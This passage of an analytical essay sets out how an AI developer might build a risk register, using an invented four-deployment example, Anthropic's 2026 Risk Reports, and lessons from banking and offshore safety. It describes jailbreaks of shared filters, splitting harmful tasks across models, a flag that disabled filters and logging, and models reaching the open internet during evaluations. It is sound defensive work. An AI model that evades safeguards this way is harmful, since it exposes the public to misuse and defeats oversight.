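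Ratings in words can also hide changes in risk. If the shared filter's miss rate doubled from 5% to 10%, D2's residual risk would double, but its rating might stay "low".

The worst problem with numbers is that people tend to trust them too much. The invented figure of 0.1 for D2 looks exact, but a real developer might know only that between 50 and 800 people a year make an attempt, that 0.2% to 5% of them would succeed, and that the filter misses 2% to 10%. D2 would lead to one incident every 500 years if every input were at the low end of its range, and four a year if every input were at the high end.

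Experience would do little to narrow this range. If incidents happened independently, about 90% of years would pass without one at a true rate of 0.1 a year, and about 37% would even at a rate of one a year. Some incidents might also go unnoticed.

Rough numbers can still support useful comparisons. D2 and D4 use the same model and the same filter. If attempts on the two deployments are equally likely to succeed and to get past the filter, D2 has 40 times the risk of D4 because it receives 40 times as many attempts, whatever those rates are. A developer with time to investigate only one of the two should choose D2, even if it has little confidence in the figure of 0.1.

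### Estimating AI risk from tests and expert judgement

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes an early method for estimating the inputs to a risk score instead of guessing them. Analysts choose a specific scenario, such as one kind of cyberattack, and estimate the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that each step of the attack works, and the damage if every step works. They first make these estimates for attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then judge how the estimates would change if attackers had a model with a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of what models can do.

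The experts give a most likely value and a range for each input. A computer then repeatedly draws values from those ranges, a technique called *Monte Carlo simulation*, and produces a spread of possible results. For D2, this would show how unlikely it is that all three inputs are at their highest at once, if their errors are unrelated.

The method is more informative than the invented table because it starts with attackers who do not use AI. The table includes every serious incident in which the model helped, including some that would have happened anyway. A developer has to subtract those to know how much risk the model adds.

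An early pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), estimated the likelihood that someone would successfully create malware. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extended the approach to nine models of cyber risk. It combined scores from Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench, with estimates from human experts and from AI models that simulated experts. The results suggested that AI makes attacks faster and more effective and lets attackers reach more targets.

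These results are estimates of what experts expect, and there is little real-world data to check them against. Murray and colleagues mention biological weapons as an exception, because the absence of recent attacks at least limits how high the risk can have been. Benchmarks can also stop being informative as models improve, because a test that every new model passes cannot show which one is more dangerous. This has already happened with Anthropic's most concrete tests. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* and the work by Murray, Touzet and Campos all come from SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, so the approach also needs testing by other groups. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still described risk modelling for the most advanced AI as nascent compared with practice in other safety-critical industries.

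Feakins and colleagues are more sceptical, and expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly on AI systems because the systems are so complex and unpredictable. They also note that multiplying probability by severity gives little guidance when the harm is human extinction, because even a negligible probability then seems to produce an infinite risk.

A sensible compromise is to record numbers with ranges and use words only for display, with each word standing for a fixed band of numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues, whose approach Murray and colleagues summarise, use bands that each span orders of magnitude. Such bands can still put two risks in the wrong order, but anyone who doubts the order can check the recorded numbers. The invented developer's entry for D2 might look like this.

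| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment | D2, newer public model |
| Threat model | Someone with an ordinary account uses the model for serious misuse |
| Owner | Head of consumer products |
| Inherent risk, without the filter | 2 incidents a year |
| Residual risk | 0.1 incidents a year (range 0.002 to 4) |
| Current risk | 0.1 incidents a year; no known bypass |
| Risk indicator | Score on a test of dangerous knowledge; a rise of 10 points triggers a new estimate of the success rate |
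| Safeguard level required | Filter miss rate of 0.05 or lower |
| Evidence | Attempts: monitoring logs, September 2026. Success rate: expert judgement, August 2026. Miss rate: internal test, October 2026 |
| Shared safeguards | Filter, also used by D1 and D4 |
| Action plan | Safeguards team to test the filter on newer ways of evading it by 15 January 2027; owner to review the decision to accept the risk afterwards |

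The success rate is probably the weakest input because, as the evidence field shows, it rests on expert judgement. A more precise miss rate would not make up for that.

### How the published frameworks score

Developers' public frameworks contain few of the figures that such an entry needs. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, most of them about how the company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could improve a great deal by adopting one another's practices.

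Copying would help least with the analysis of risk, where the best possible score was 39%. None of the companies published probability or severity scores for the risks they had identified. None fully defined the risk it would tolerate as a probability multiplied by a severity, and none scored above 10% for even attaching a probability to a scenario described in words. Some do put numbers on severity. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition sets a minimum severity but no limit on how often the company would accept such harm.

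Ownership was patchy too. Microsoft scored 75% for naming the people responsible for each risk, Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 10% and Google DeepMind zero.

Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in companies' frameworks, so a company with a good private register could still score badly. They used Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. The criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and both teams include people from SaferAI, so a high score partly reflects how closely a company follows SaferAI's recommendations. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

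One criterion is whether a company has a system for aggregating risk data and reporting it to senior managers and the board. OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 75%, the highest mark given, meaning good coverage with minor gaps. But elsewhere Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta aggregate their data. OpenAI earned its mark for compiling one report on capabilities and another on safeguards and sending them to its internal safety group. Those reports concern individual models, so a company can do well on this criterion without adding up the risk across its deployments.

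## Adding up risk across models

The hypothetical developer has an estimate of serious misuse for each of D1 to D4. Its board will want to know the company's total risk, and the answer depends on the method for combining the estimates.

| Method | Result for D1 to D4 | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Take the riskiest deployment | 0.1 incidents a year (D2) | Deciding where to look first |
| Sum the expected incidents | 0.1325 incidents a year | Comparing the portfolio with a company-wide limit or with last year |
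| Work out the chance of at least one incident | 12.4% a year | Harms so grave that one incident would be a catastrophe |
| Keep a level for each threat model, with no total | Misuse 0.1325; sabotage separate | Harms that have no common unit |

### What each method leaves out

Reporting only the riskiest deployment's risk is quick, but in the example it misses 0.0325 incidents a year, about a quarter of the total. The result also depends on how the developer divides its deployments into rows. If the developer split D2's row into ten equal rows, one for each sales region, each would show 0.01. D3 would become the riskiest deployment, at 0.02, and the reported figure would fall by four-fifths even though the actual risk hadn't changed. A rule that limits only the risk of each row has the same weakness.

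Splitting a row does not change the sum, which is 0.01 + 0.1 + 0.02 + 0.0025 = 0.1325 incidents a year, or about one every seven and a half years. These rates are averages, so they can be added even if the incidents are not independent. Multiplying miss rates can give the wrong answer if the misses are not independent.

The sum describes the current portfolio, so subtracting a model's row can give a poor estimate of the risk after the developer retires that model. Suppose the developer retires D1, and the 200 people a year who would have tried to misuse it move to D2, where they are ten times as likely to succeed. D2 then receives 400 attempts a year, and its rate doubles to 0.2. The total rises to 0.2225, whereas subtracting D1's row would give a fall to 0.1225.

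For some harms, such as the release of a pandemic pathogen, the developer mostly wants to know how likely it is that an incident will happen at all. If incidents occur independently and at a steady average rate, the calculation is:

*chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−0.1325) = 0.124*

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The result is 12.4% for one year and, at the same rate, about 73% for ten years. When the rate is low, the yearly chance is close to the sum, so it hardly matters which is used. At high rates the chance becomes less informative. If the rate doubled from three incidents a year to six, the chance would rise only from 95% to 99.8%.

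In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that risks were low "for each of our priority threat models", without combining its four ratings. This avoids comparing a chemical attack with a corrupted safety experiment, but someone still has to combine the risks within each threat model. Anthropic divided sabotage into eight main pathways, including planting weaknesses in code and poisoning future models' training data. Suppose, for illustration, that "very low" meant a chance below 1% a year. Eight independent pathways at 0.9% each would have a combined chance of about 7%, and nobody could calculate that from eight ratings of "very low".

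### When one filter protects several models

Suppose somebody finds a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that defeats the filter shared by D1, D2 and D4.

| Deployment | Incidents a year, filter works as recorded | Incidents a year, filter defeated everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| D2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| D3 (no filter) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| D4 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.1325 | 2.27 |

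The total becomes about 17 times as large, and the chance of at least one incident in a year rises from 12.4% to about 90%.

The filter affects the total more than any single deployment in the table. If the developer shut down D2 and everyone who wanted to misuse it gave up, the total would fall by 0.1. Losing the filter for a year would add about 2.14. Losing it for a month would add about 0.18, which is more than the whole portfolio's normal total for a year. The filter has no row in the table because it is not a deployment, so the owners of D1, D2 and D4 may each assume that someone else is looking after it.

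Most of the increase, 1.9 of the 2.14, comes from D2. Giving D1 and D4 their own filters would therefore reduce the worst case only a little. The developer would reduce it more by adding a safeguard to D2 that the same jailbreak could not defeat.

The normal total does not show how likely the filter is to fail everywhere at once. A filter with a 5% miss rate could be steady, missing one attempt in twenty every year, or all-or-nothing, catching every attempt in nineteen years out of twenty and none in the other because a jailbreak has spread. The expected total is 0.1325 incidents a year with either filter. With the all-or-nothing filter, the chance of at least one incident in a year is about 6.4%, roughly half of what it is with the steady one. But the chance of two or more is about 3.3%, four times the 0.8% with the steady filter. A board that saw only the chance of at least one incident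 would therefore prefer the filter that is more likely to allow several in a year.

A register can deal with this by giving a second total for every shared safeguard, calculated as if that safeguard had failed everywhere.

Anthropic has put considerable effort into finding what it calls universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful questions. According to its February report, Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and an average of more than 100 hackers a month had taken part since May 2025. It also hires firms to search hidden parts of the internet for jailbreaks on sale and for leaked API keys, especially from organisations that are exempt from its filters. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported evidence that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

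Two safeguards can also fail together because they depend on the same setting. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian-language article about the lapse on the contractors' platforms, reports that an internal flag meant only for employees turned off both the filters' blocking and the logging. Traffic under that flag reached none of the monitoring systems, and Anthropic could find it only by going back to the raw transcripts. Someone counting safeguards would have counted the filter and the monitoring system separately, even though one flag disabled both. The record for each safeguard should therefore list everything that can switch it off, so that staff can spot items that two safeguards share.

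In other industries, engineers sometimes set goals that rule out this kind of dependence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life". The invented developer could not promise anything similar for D2, because the filter is the only safeguard there that acts before the harm occurs.

### What banks know about shared failures

American bank regulators addressed a similar problem in SR 11-7, the letter on model risk that they replaced in 2026. They told banks to consider the risk from each model and from all of them in aggregate, but gave no formula for the aggregate. They said aggregate risk depends on how models interact and whether they share assumptions, data or methods, because one mistake could then make several models wrong at once. Two AI models behind the same filter carry a similar risk, because both rely on the examples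 used to train it.

During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, many banks could not quickly work out how much they stood to lose across all their branches and subsidiaries. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, responded with *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013). Ten years later, the committee found that only two of the 31 major banks it assessed fully complied with these principles. An AI developer has far fewer deployments than a large bank has loans, so adding up its risks should be easier, though its deployments probably change faster.

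### Studying the most capable model first

Anthropic's two 2026 Risk Reports focus mostly on its most capable models, so their conclusions about overall risk depend a good deal on brief arguments that the other models add little to it.

For automated research, the argument about the other models in February was one sentence long. The case for low risk relied on what Opus 4.6 could not do, and the other models were weaker. For sabotage, Anthropic wrote about three pages. It believed that its other models posed similar or less risk than Opus 4.6 because the vast majority met at least one of three conditions:

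- They had done about as well in alignment tests, and people used them in similar or less extensive ways.
- They were so much less capable that they would be of little concern even with dangerous goals.
- The way people used them probably gave them far fewer chances to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic then tested the two models that fitted these conditions least well, the version that rarely refuses and Claude Gov. The first showed modest increases in measures of deception and self-preservation, but stayed within the very low range of recent models. Anthropic saw no clear sign that the model was deliberately doing badly on tests. Claude Gov showed little or no change in measures of deception and sabotage. Anthropic described both assessments as lightweight, and they relied only on automated tests of behaviour.

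Anthropic's August report featured Mythos 5 and Model 2. Judging by its table of contents, the section on other models is about a page long and follows nearly sixty pages on misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the report, so their "relatively lightweight" outside review probably could not check the report's claims about the other models.

The method works if risk rises with capability and no other deployment has weaker safeguards than the featured one. In the hypothetical table, more capable models have higher success rates and weaker safeguards have higher miss rates. If both rates are at least as high for the featured deployment as for another deployment, the other can have more incidents only if it receives more attempts.

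Ranking models by capability is difficult. Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most capable model in February, but Sonnet 4.5 beat it on one of two long virology tests. Haiku 4.5 beat Sonnet 4 on the same test, although Anthropic had chosen Sonnet 4 to represent the models with weaker protections. Anthropic sensibly responded by reporting the highest score that any comparable model had achieved.

Anthropic was less cautious where it had not tested Opus 4.6. In one trial, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 2.53 times as high as those who had only the internet, just below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6, which might have helped participants more than Opus 4 did. It still applied its stronger protections to both models.

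The condition about safeguards fails more often. In February, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from Anthropic's filters, and a few hundred other users had exemptions. Claude Gov did not require the filters for any users. Anthropic disclosed all this, and its vetting should keep the number of attempts down, but an argument about a model with its filters barely applies to the same model without them. In the invented example, D3 has 2 attempts a year and D2 has 200, but D3 would be as dangerous as D2 if it had 10.

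Events later in the year showed how much the less protected deployments could matter. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* notes that the February report had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, though the filters there were off at the time. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations in outside firms' test environments. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices, and it is building software to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than it intends. A list of the places where people were running the most capable model might have revealed these gaps, which a longer analysis of the model's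 abilities would not have done.

A developer's other deployments may together pose a non-negligible risk even if each is safer than the featured model. For example, ten older models, each with a tenth of the featured model's risk, would double the total.

A developer could keep most of this method's convenience while also scoring, for each threat model, any deployment with a higher success rate, a higher miss rate or more attempts than the featured one. If the invented developer featured D2, the only other deployment it would score is D3, which has a higher miss rate. D2 and D3 together account for 0.12 of the 0.1325 incidents a year, or about 91%.

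### Work split among several models

Some harm would not appear in any row of the register, because no single model does enough to cause it. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this by dividing harmful tasks between a capable model, which did the difficult parts that looked innocent, and a weaker model that was more willing to do the rest. In one test involving harmful code, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time together, while neither exceeded 3% alone. Both models are long out of date, but the experiment showed that a developer could test two models separately, find each safe, and still miss what they could do together.

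Later research found related problems in newer models. In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) split harmful tasks into parts that looked harmless, and the attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o. A small monitoring model that considered all the parts so far, instead of each one separately, stopped 93% of them. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) also found such attacks effective and recommended safeguards that track a user's requests over time.

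In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) showed that even a well-protected model's harmless answers could help an attacker. They trained an openly available model on such answers and closed about 40% of the gap between it and an unrestricted frontier model on dangerous chemistry. The frontier model's filter had nothing to block, so its miss rate would not have reflected the harm.

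These results fit Nancy Leveson's older argument in safety engineering that safety is a property of a whole system, so engineers cannot establish it by checking the parts one at a time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012).

A register can include a portfolio-level entry for work that someone splits across deployments. The main safeguard would be monitoring that connects one person's requests across D1, D2 and D4. The entry's owner would have to record where this monitoring is impossible, for example because a cloud company holds the logs or because the person opens accounts under different names. The developer also cannot see what someone does with another company's model or with a model they have downloaded.

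When a task is split among different developers' models, it is difficult to say how much of the risk belongs to each developer. Anthropic uses two measures in its Risk Reports. *Marginal* risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. *Absolute* risk is what the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

If an attacker needs one model from each of two companies, removing either model would prevent the harm. Each company's marginal risk therefore equals the whole harm, and adding the two would count it twice. If the attacker instead needs only one capable model and could get it from any of five companies, each company could truthfully report a marginal risk of about zero, although the harm is just as likely. The absolute measure still counts that harm, so a register should record both measures.

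### Objections to a single total

Different kinds of harm are hard to add together. There is no obvious way to weigh a thousand stolen bank accounts against one death, and whoever chooses the weights will affect the result more than most of the measurements do. Defining risk narrowly makes this less of a problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* contrasts the definitions in two international standards. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can include good outcomes. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people, which is much easier to add up.

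Engineers can also combine risks without reducing them to one number. An F–N diagram shows how often a company should expect an accident that kills at least *N* people, for every value of *N*. Suppose one deployment causes an accident with 10 deaths once in ten years on average, and another causes one with 1,000 deaths once in a thousand years. Each averages one death a year, so a total of expected deaths would count them equally. The diagram would show 0.101 accidents a year with at least 10 deaths and 0.001 with at least 1,000, and a board could set a separate limit for each.

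Even an F–N diagram can count the same harm twice. Anthropic worries about sabotage partly because it could make the other catastrophes more likely, and suggests measuring its damage by how much it raises their probability. If the estimate for those catastrophes already includes the ones sabotage would cause, adding a separate figure for sabotage would overstate the total. A developer should count either causes or final outcomes.

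A second complaint is that the inputs are guesses. D2's wide range alone makes the last two digits of 0.1325 meaningless as a forecast. Errors may not cancel out as more rows are added, because D1, D2 and D4 use the same estimate of the filter's miss rate. If the true rate were 10%, all three would double and the total would be 0.245.

A company that refuses to add up its risks still has to make an overall judgement. In February, Anthropic concluded from its four separate ratings that its continued development and deployment of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test". That conclusion requires some view of the combined risk, even if nobody writes it down. A written sum at least lets critics find the figure they disagree with and recalculate the result.

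The objection that a total will reassure people too much is harder to answer. The figure of 0.1325 leaves out sabotage by the internal model, theft of the weights, work split among models and any deployment missing from the list. Executives may still remember it as the company's total risk. If the entry owners' bonuses depend on the figure, they will also be tempted to lower their guesses, which would be hard to prove wrong with inputs this uncertain.

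On balance, a developer should add up risk within each threat model, where the incidents are reasonably alike, but not across threat models. It should always report each sum with its range, the total if a shared safeguard failed, and a list of what the sum leaves out. A board that reads "0.1325 incidents a year, or 2.27 if one jailbreak defeats the filter" is much more likely to ask about the filter than a board that sees only the first figure.

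## Tracking whether each safeguard is in place and working

The invented developer's total of 0.1325 incidents a year is based on the assumption that the shared filter is working on D1, D2 and D4 and misses only 5% of harmful attempts. To check this, the developer has to find out whether every safeguard on every deployment is installed, whether the traffic passes through it, and whether it stops what it should.

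A good answer to one question does not settle the others. Engineers may have installed the filter on D2, but one customer's requests may bypass it. The filter may check every request but miss a kind of attack that was unknown when the developer trained it. Or it may have done well in a test on D2, but engineers may not yet have connected it to the newest deployment.

Anthropic's monitoring of how its own staff use AI is an example of partial coverage. A commentary on the company's August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that this monitoring still does not cover all employees or all usage on sensitive computing clusters. It cannot detect sabotage in the sessions it misses, however well it works in the sessions it covers.

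### A record for each safeguard

The entries for D1, D2 and D4 all link to the invented developer's record for its shared filter, which might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safeguard | Shared filter, version 7 |
| Owner | Head of safeguards |
| Required performance | Misses no more than 5% of harmful attempts; blocks no more than 1 in 1,000 harmless requests |
| Deployments served | D1, D2, D4 |
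| Coverage, last week of November 2026 | D1: 100%. D2: 100%. D4: not yet counted |
| Last test | October 2026: 1,000 simulated attempts on D2 |
| Result | 50 missed, a miss rate of 0.05 |
| Evidence expires | 15 January 2027, or earlier if the filter or the model behind it changes |
| Settings that can switch it off | List of exempt customers; flag for staff testing |
| Public description | "All requests from the public pass through the filter" |

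Each deployment needs its own coverage figure. D4's recorded risk of 0.0025 incidents a year assumes full coverage, so its owner should mark that figure as provisional until someone has measured D4's coverage. The test result may also vary by deployment, because the testers used D2 and the filter could do better or worse on answers from D1's older model.

The expiry date prevents an old test result from staying in the register indefinitely. If the date passes without a new test, the register could switch to the highest miss rate in the filter's range, 0.10. D2's risk would then double to 0.2 incidents a year, giving its owner a good reason to ask for a test.

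Developers' published frameworks are seldom this specific. The Future of Life Institute compared the 2025 versions and found that Anthropic's standard for its stronger deployment protections described high-level outcomes but no measurable protocols. Google DeepMind left out concrete security measures because it expected them to change substantially. OpenAI came closest to a safeguard record with its Safeguards Report, which covers the paths to severe harm, the safeguards against them, their measured efficacy, the residual risk and any notable limitations. Anthropic has since replaced the policy the institute assessed.

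### What offshore platforms do

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The crew had set the platform's fire pumps to manual start to protect divers in the water, and nobody could reach the pumps once the fire began. A list of installed equipment would have included those pumps even though nobody could start them during the fire.

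British law now requires the operator of an offshore installation to identify its *safety-critical elements*. These are the parts whose failure could cause or substantially contribute to a major accident, and the parts meant to prevent one or limit its effects, such as gas detectors and emergency shutdown valves. The operator writes a *performance standard* for each element, stating what the element must do. Engineers often write these standards under five headings, which also work fairly well for an AI filter. The figures below are invented.

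| Heading | Emergency shutdown valve | AI filter |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Closes fully within 30 seconds | Misses no more than 5% of harmful attempts |
| Availability | Ready whenever gas is flowing | Screens every request it is meant to screen |
| Reliability | Closes on 99 of 100 demands | Returns a verdict on all but one request in a million; the user gets no answer without one |
| Survivability | Still closes after 15 minutes in a fire | Staff restore the required miss rate within 48 hours of a new jailbreak |
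| Dependencies | Needs a signal from the gas detectors | Needs the account system to identify exempt customers correctly |

The operator must also arrange for independent and competent people to examine the safety-critical elements and check that they are suitable and in good condition. These examiners may work for the same company, but they must be sufficiently independent of those responsible for the equipment. An AI developer could give the job to a team that does not report to the head of safeguards. The team would choose its own accounts on D1, D2 and D4 and send its own test requests, rather than only reading the owner's test results.

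The comparison is limited because attackers study a filter for weaknesses, whereas a valve wears out at a rate that engineers can estimate from thousands of similar valves. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic promises to maintain the rigour of its protections but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". A standard for a filter should therefore name the kind of attacker it applies to, and the owner has to keep retesting the filter.

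### Warning signs before an incident

Serious incidents on D2 are too rare to show whether anyone is maintaining the filter properly, so the developer needs to count something that happens more often.

Refineries have the same problem. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and the American Petroleum Institute, a trade body, later published Recommended Practice 754, a guide to safety indicators. It sorts indicators into four tiers, with *lagging* indicators, which count harm that has already happened, in the top tiers and more *leading* indicators, which can warn of future harm, in the lower ones.

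| Tier | In a refinery | For an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A leak with serious consequences | A confirmed case of serious misuse |
| 2 | A leak with lesser consequences | A dangerous answer reaches a user, with no known harm |
| 3 | Demands on safety systems; equipment that fails an inspection | Confirmed harmful attempts that the filter blocks; a filter that fails a test |
| 4 | Overdue inspections; overdue repairs | Overdue filter tests; deployments with no coverage count; overdue actions |

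A *demand on a safety system* is an occasion when it has to act. If a relief valve opens and prevents a tank from bursting, the refinery counts the event even though the valve worked, because something upstream had gone wrong. Counting demands on the filter would help the AI developer check its risk estimates. It expects 200 harmful attempts a year on D2, of which the filter should block about 190. If staff confirm 380 blocked attempts in a year, the true number is probably nearer 400 and D2's risk nearer 0.2. A sudden fall in the count would also be worth investigating, because harmful requests may have stopped reaching the filter.

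Raw counts of blocked requests are much less useful, because most filters also block harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper by Anthropic researchers on the company's filters, reports that a new version refused 0.05% of real traffic. At 10 million requests a week, that would be 5,000 refusals, and staff might find only a few attempts at misuse among them.

Overdue tests are easier to count, though the number can be misleading. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its policy ended. These evaluations tested models' abilities rather than safeguards, but the register would track them the same way. Anthropic said the delay had improved the evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The delay was trivial and the explanation is plausible, but a longer interval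 reduces the number of overdue tests without anyone doing more testing, so the register should also record changes to the interval. Anthropic also found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which a count of overdue tests would not have revealed.

### Measuring coverage

The developer can calculate a filter's coverage from two numbers:

*coverage = requests screened ÷ requests served*

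The filter can count the requests it screens. A separate system, such as the servers that run the model, should count the requests the developer serves. If both numbers came from the filter, measured coverage would always be 100%, even if some requests bypassed the filter.

The filter's log has no entry for a request that never reached it. If an engineer routes a customer's requests around the filter, the log looks the same as if the customer had stopped using the model. Anthropic's records had this kind of gap during the lapse on its contractors' platforms.

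When a filter is good, even a small gap in its coverage can greatly increase risk. Suppose D2's filter stops 95% of the harmful attempts it screens, but screens only 9.5 million of the 10 million requests D2 serves in a week, so coverage is 95%. If the gap affects 5% of users and harmful attempts are spread evenly across users, the filter stops 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of all attempts. The share that gets through almost doubles, from 0.05 to 0.0975, and D2's risk rises from 0.1 to 0.195 incidents a year. The risk could be far higher if attackers discover the gap and move to it.

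The two totals can match even when some requests never reach the filter. If the filter screens 500,000 requests twice and never receives another 500,000, both systems will count 10 million. The developer can find the missing requests by giving each request an ID number when it arrives, then looking for answers whose numbers are not in the filter's log.

An average across deployments can also hide a gap. If D4 handled one request in a thousand and none of its requests reached the filter, coverage across D1, D2 and D4 would still be 99.9%. D3's users are exempt from the filter, so their requests do not count against its coverage. A developer could therefore raise its coverage by exempting customers whose requests are not reaching the filter, so the register should show the number of exempt requests beside the percentage.

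For the internal model, the developer could calculate the share of agent sessions that its monitoring covers, taking the total number of sessions from the records of the system that allocates AI chips. Anthropic's roadmap has a related goal for 1 January 2027, called "eyes on everything". The company wants central records of all its critical AI development activities and plans to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models.

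Anthropic has also begun digitally signing all its internal token traffic (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The signatures are part of a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of model weights, and they have already revealed one rare, harmless fault. A filter could sign its verdicts in a similar way, and the serving system could hold back any answer without a valid signature.

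There are two other ways to find gaps without relying on the filter's log:

- **Send test requests.** The developer can teach the filter to block a harmless phrase and send that phrase through every route each day. If the model answers, the filter is not acting on that route. The test will miss a customer who has a special setting unless it uses the same setting.
- **Search stored conversations.** Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The same outside partner had built all four. The search did not depend on records from whatever was supposed to keep the models offline. It could only find incidents that had already happened, though, and a developer can search only the transcripts it has kept.

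### From test results to a miss rate

In the invented test, the filter missed 50 of 1,000 simulated attempts. If those attempts were a random sample of real ones, the true miss rate would probably be between 3.8% and 6.5%. The standard allows at most 5%, so the filter could easily be failing it. To be about 95% confident that the filter meets the standard, the developer would need roughly 38 or fewer misses in 1,000 attempts.

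Simulated attempts are not a random sample of real ones, so D2's entry gives a wider range, 2% to 10%. Real attackers may be less skilled than the testers, or may know a trick the testers do not. Developers try to find such tricks through *red-teaming*, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report.

Bounties and red-teaming exercises rarely produce a miss rate directly. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* describes an early bounty for Anthropic's filters, in which nearly 185 active participants spent about 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten, and nobody found one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a similar result from January 2026. In more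 than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack produced answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

Such results are encouraging, but they concern *universal* jailbreaks. A filter could stop every universal jailbreak and still miss many attempts to get a single answer. Which kind of jailbreak matters more depends on the threat model. Someone trying to make a biological weapon probably needs help with many steps, while a skilled hacker may need help with only one.

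A clean result can also become outdated quickly. Anthropic held a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, with 339 researchers and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams earned a total of $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The earlier bounty may still have been well run, since the challenge involved more people and Anthropic may have been using a different version of the filter. After the challenge, a register that still listed "no universal jailbreak found" without a date or version number would have misled its readers.

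A safeguard record should separate evidence by the version of the safeguard tested. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its stronger protections does this, presenting results from large-scale human red-teaming of earlier versions of its filters separately from tests of the pre-release versions.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests developers' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though some systems had become much harder to break. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The time needed to find a jailbreak is a useful measure because it still shows progress when every safeguard eventually fails.

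*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to turn the effort needed to evade safeguards into a risk estimate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. In the example, a hypothetical developer asks a red team to evade its safeguards and uses the results to estimate that effort. The developer then uses a mathematical model to estimate how many would-be attackers the effort would discourage, and how much risk remains.

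A much simpler version for D2 assumes that everyone willing to spend the required time gets past the filter, and nobody else does. The miss rate is then the share of attackers willing to spend that time. All the figures are invented.

| Hours needed to get past the filter | Share of attackers who persist | Serious incidents a year on D2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 60% | 1.2 |

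The red team can measure the hours, at least for people like themselves. The share who persist is much harder to estimate, because few would-be attackers are available for study. A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours might take a beginner several months, or five minutes if the expert posts the method online. Even so, the calculation helps the developer decide what to do about a new jailbreak. If a bounty hunter finds a method that takes one hour instead of 40, the developer can update D2's risk the same day. Clymer and colleagues intended their method to be used this way, with the developer continually updating the estimate from new test results while the model is in use.

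### Automated red-teaming and the age of evidence

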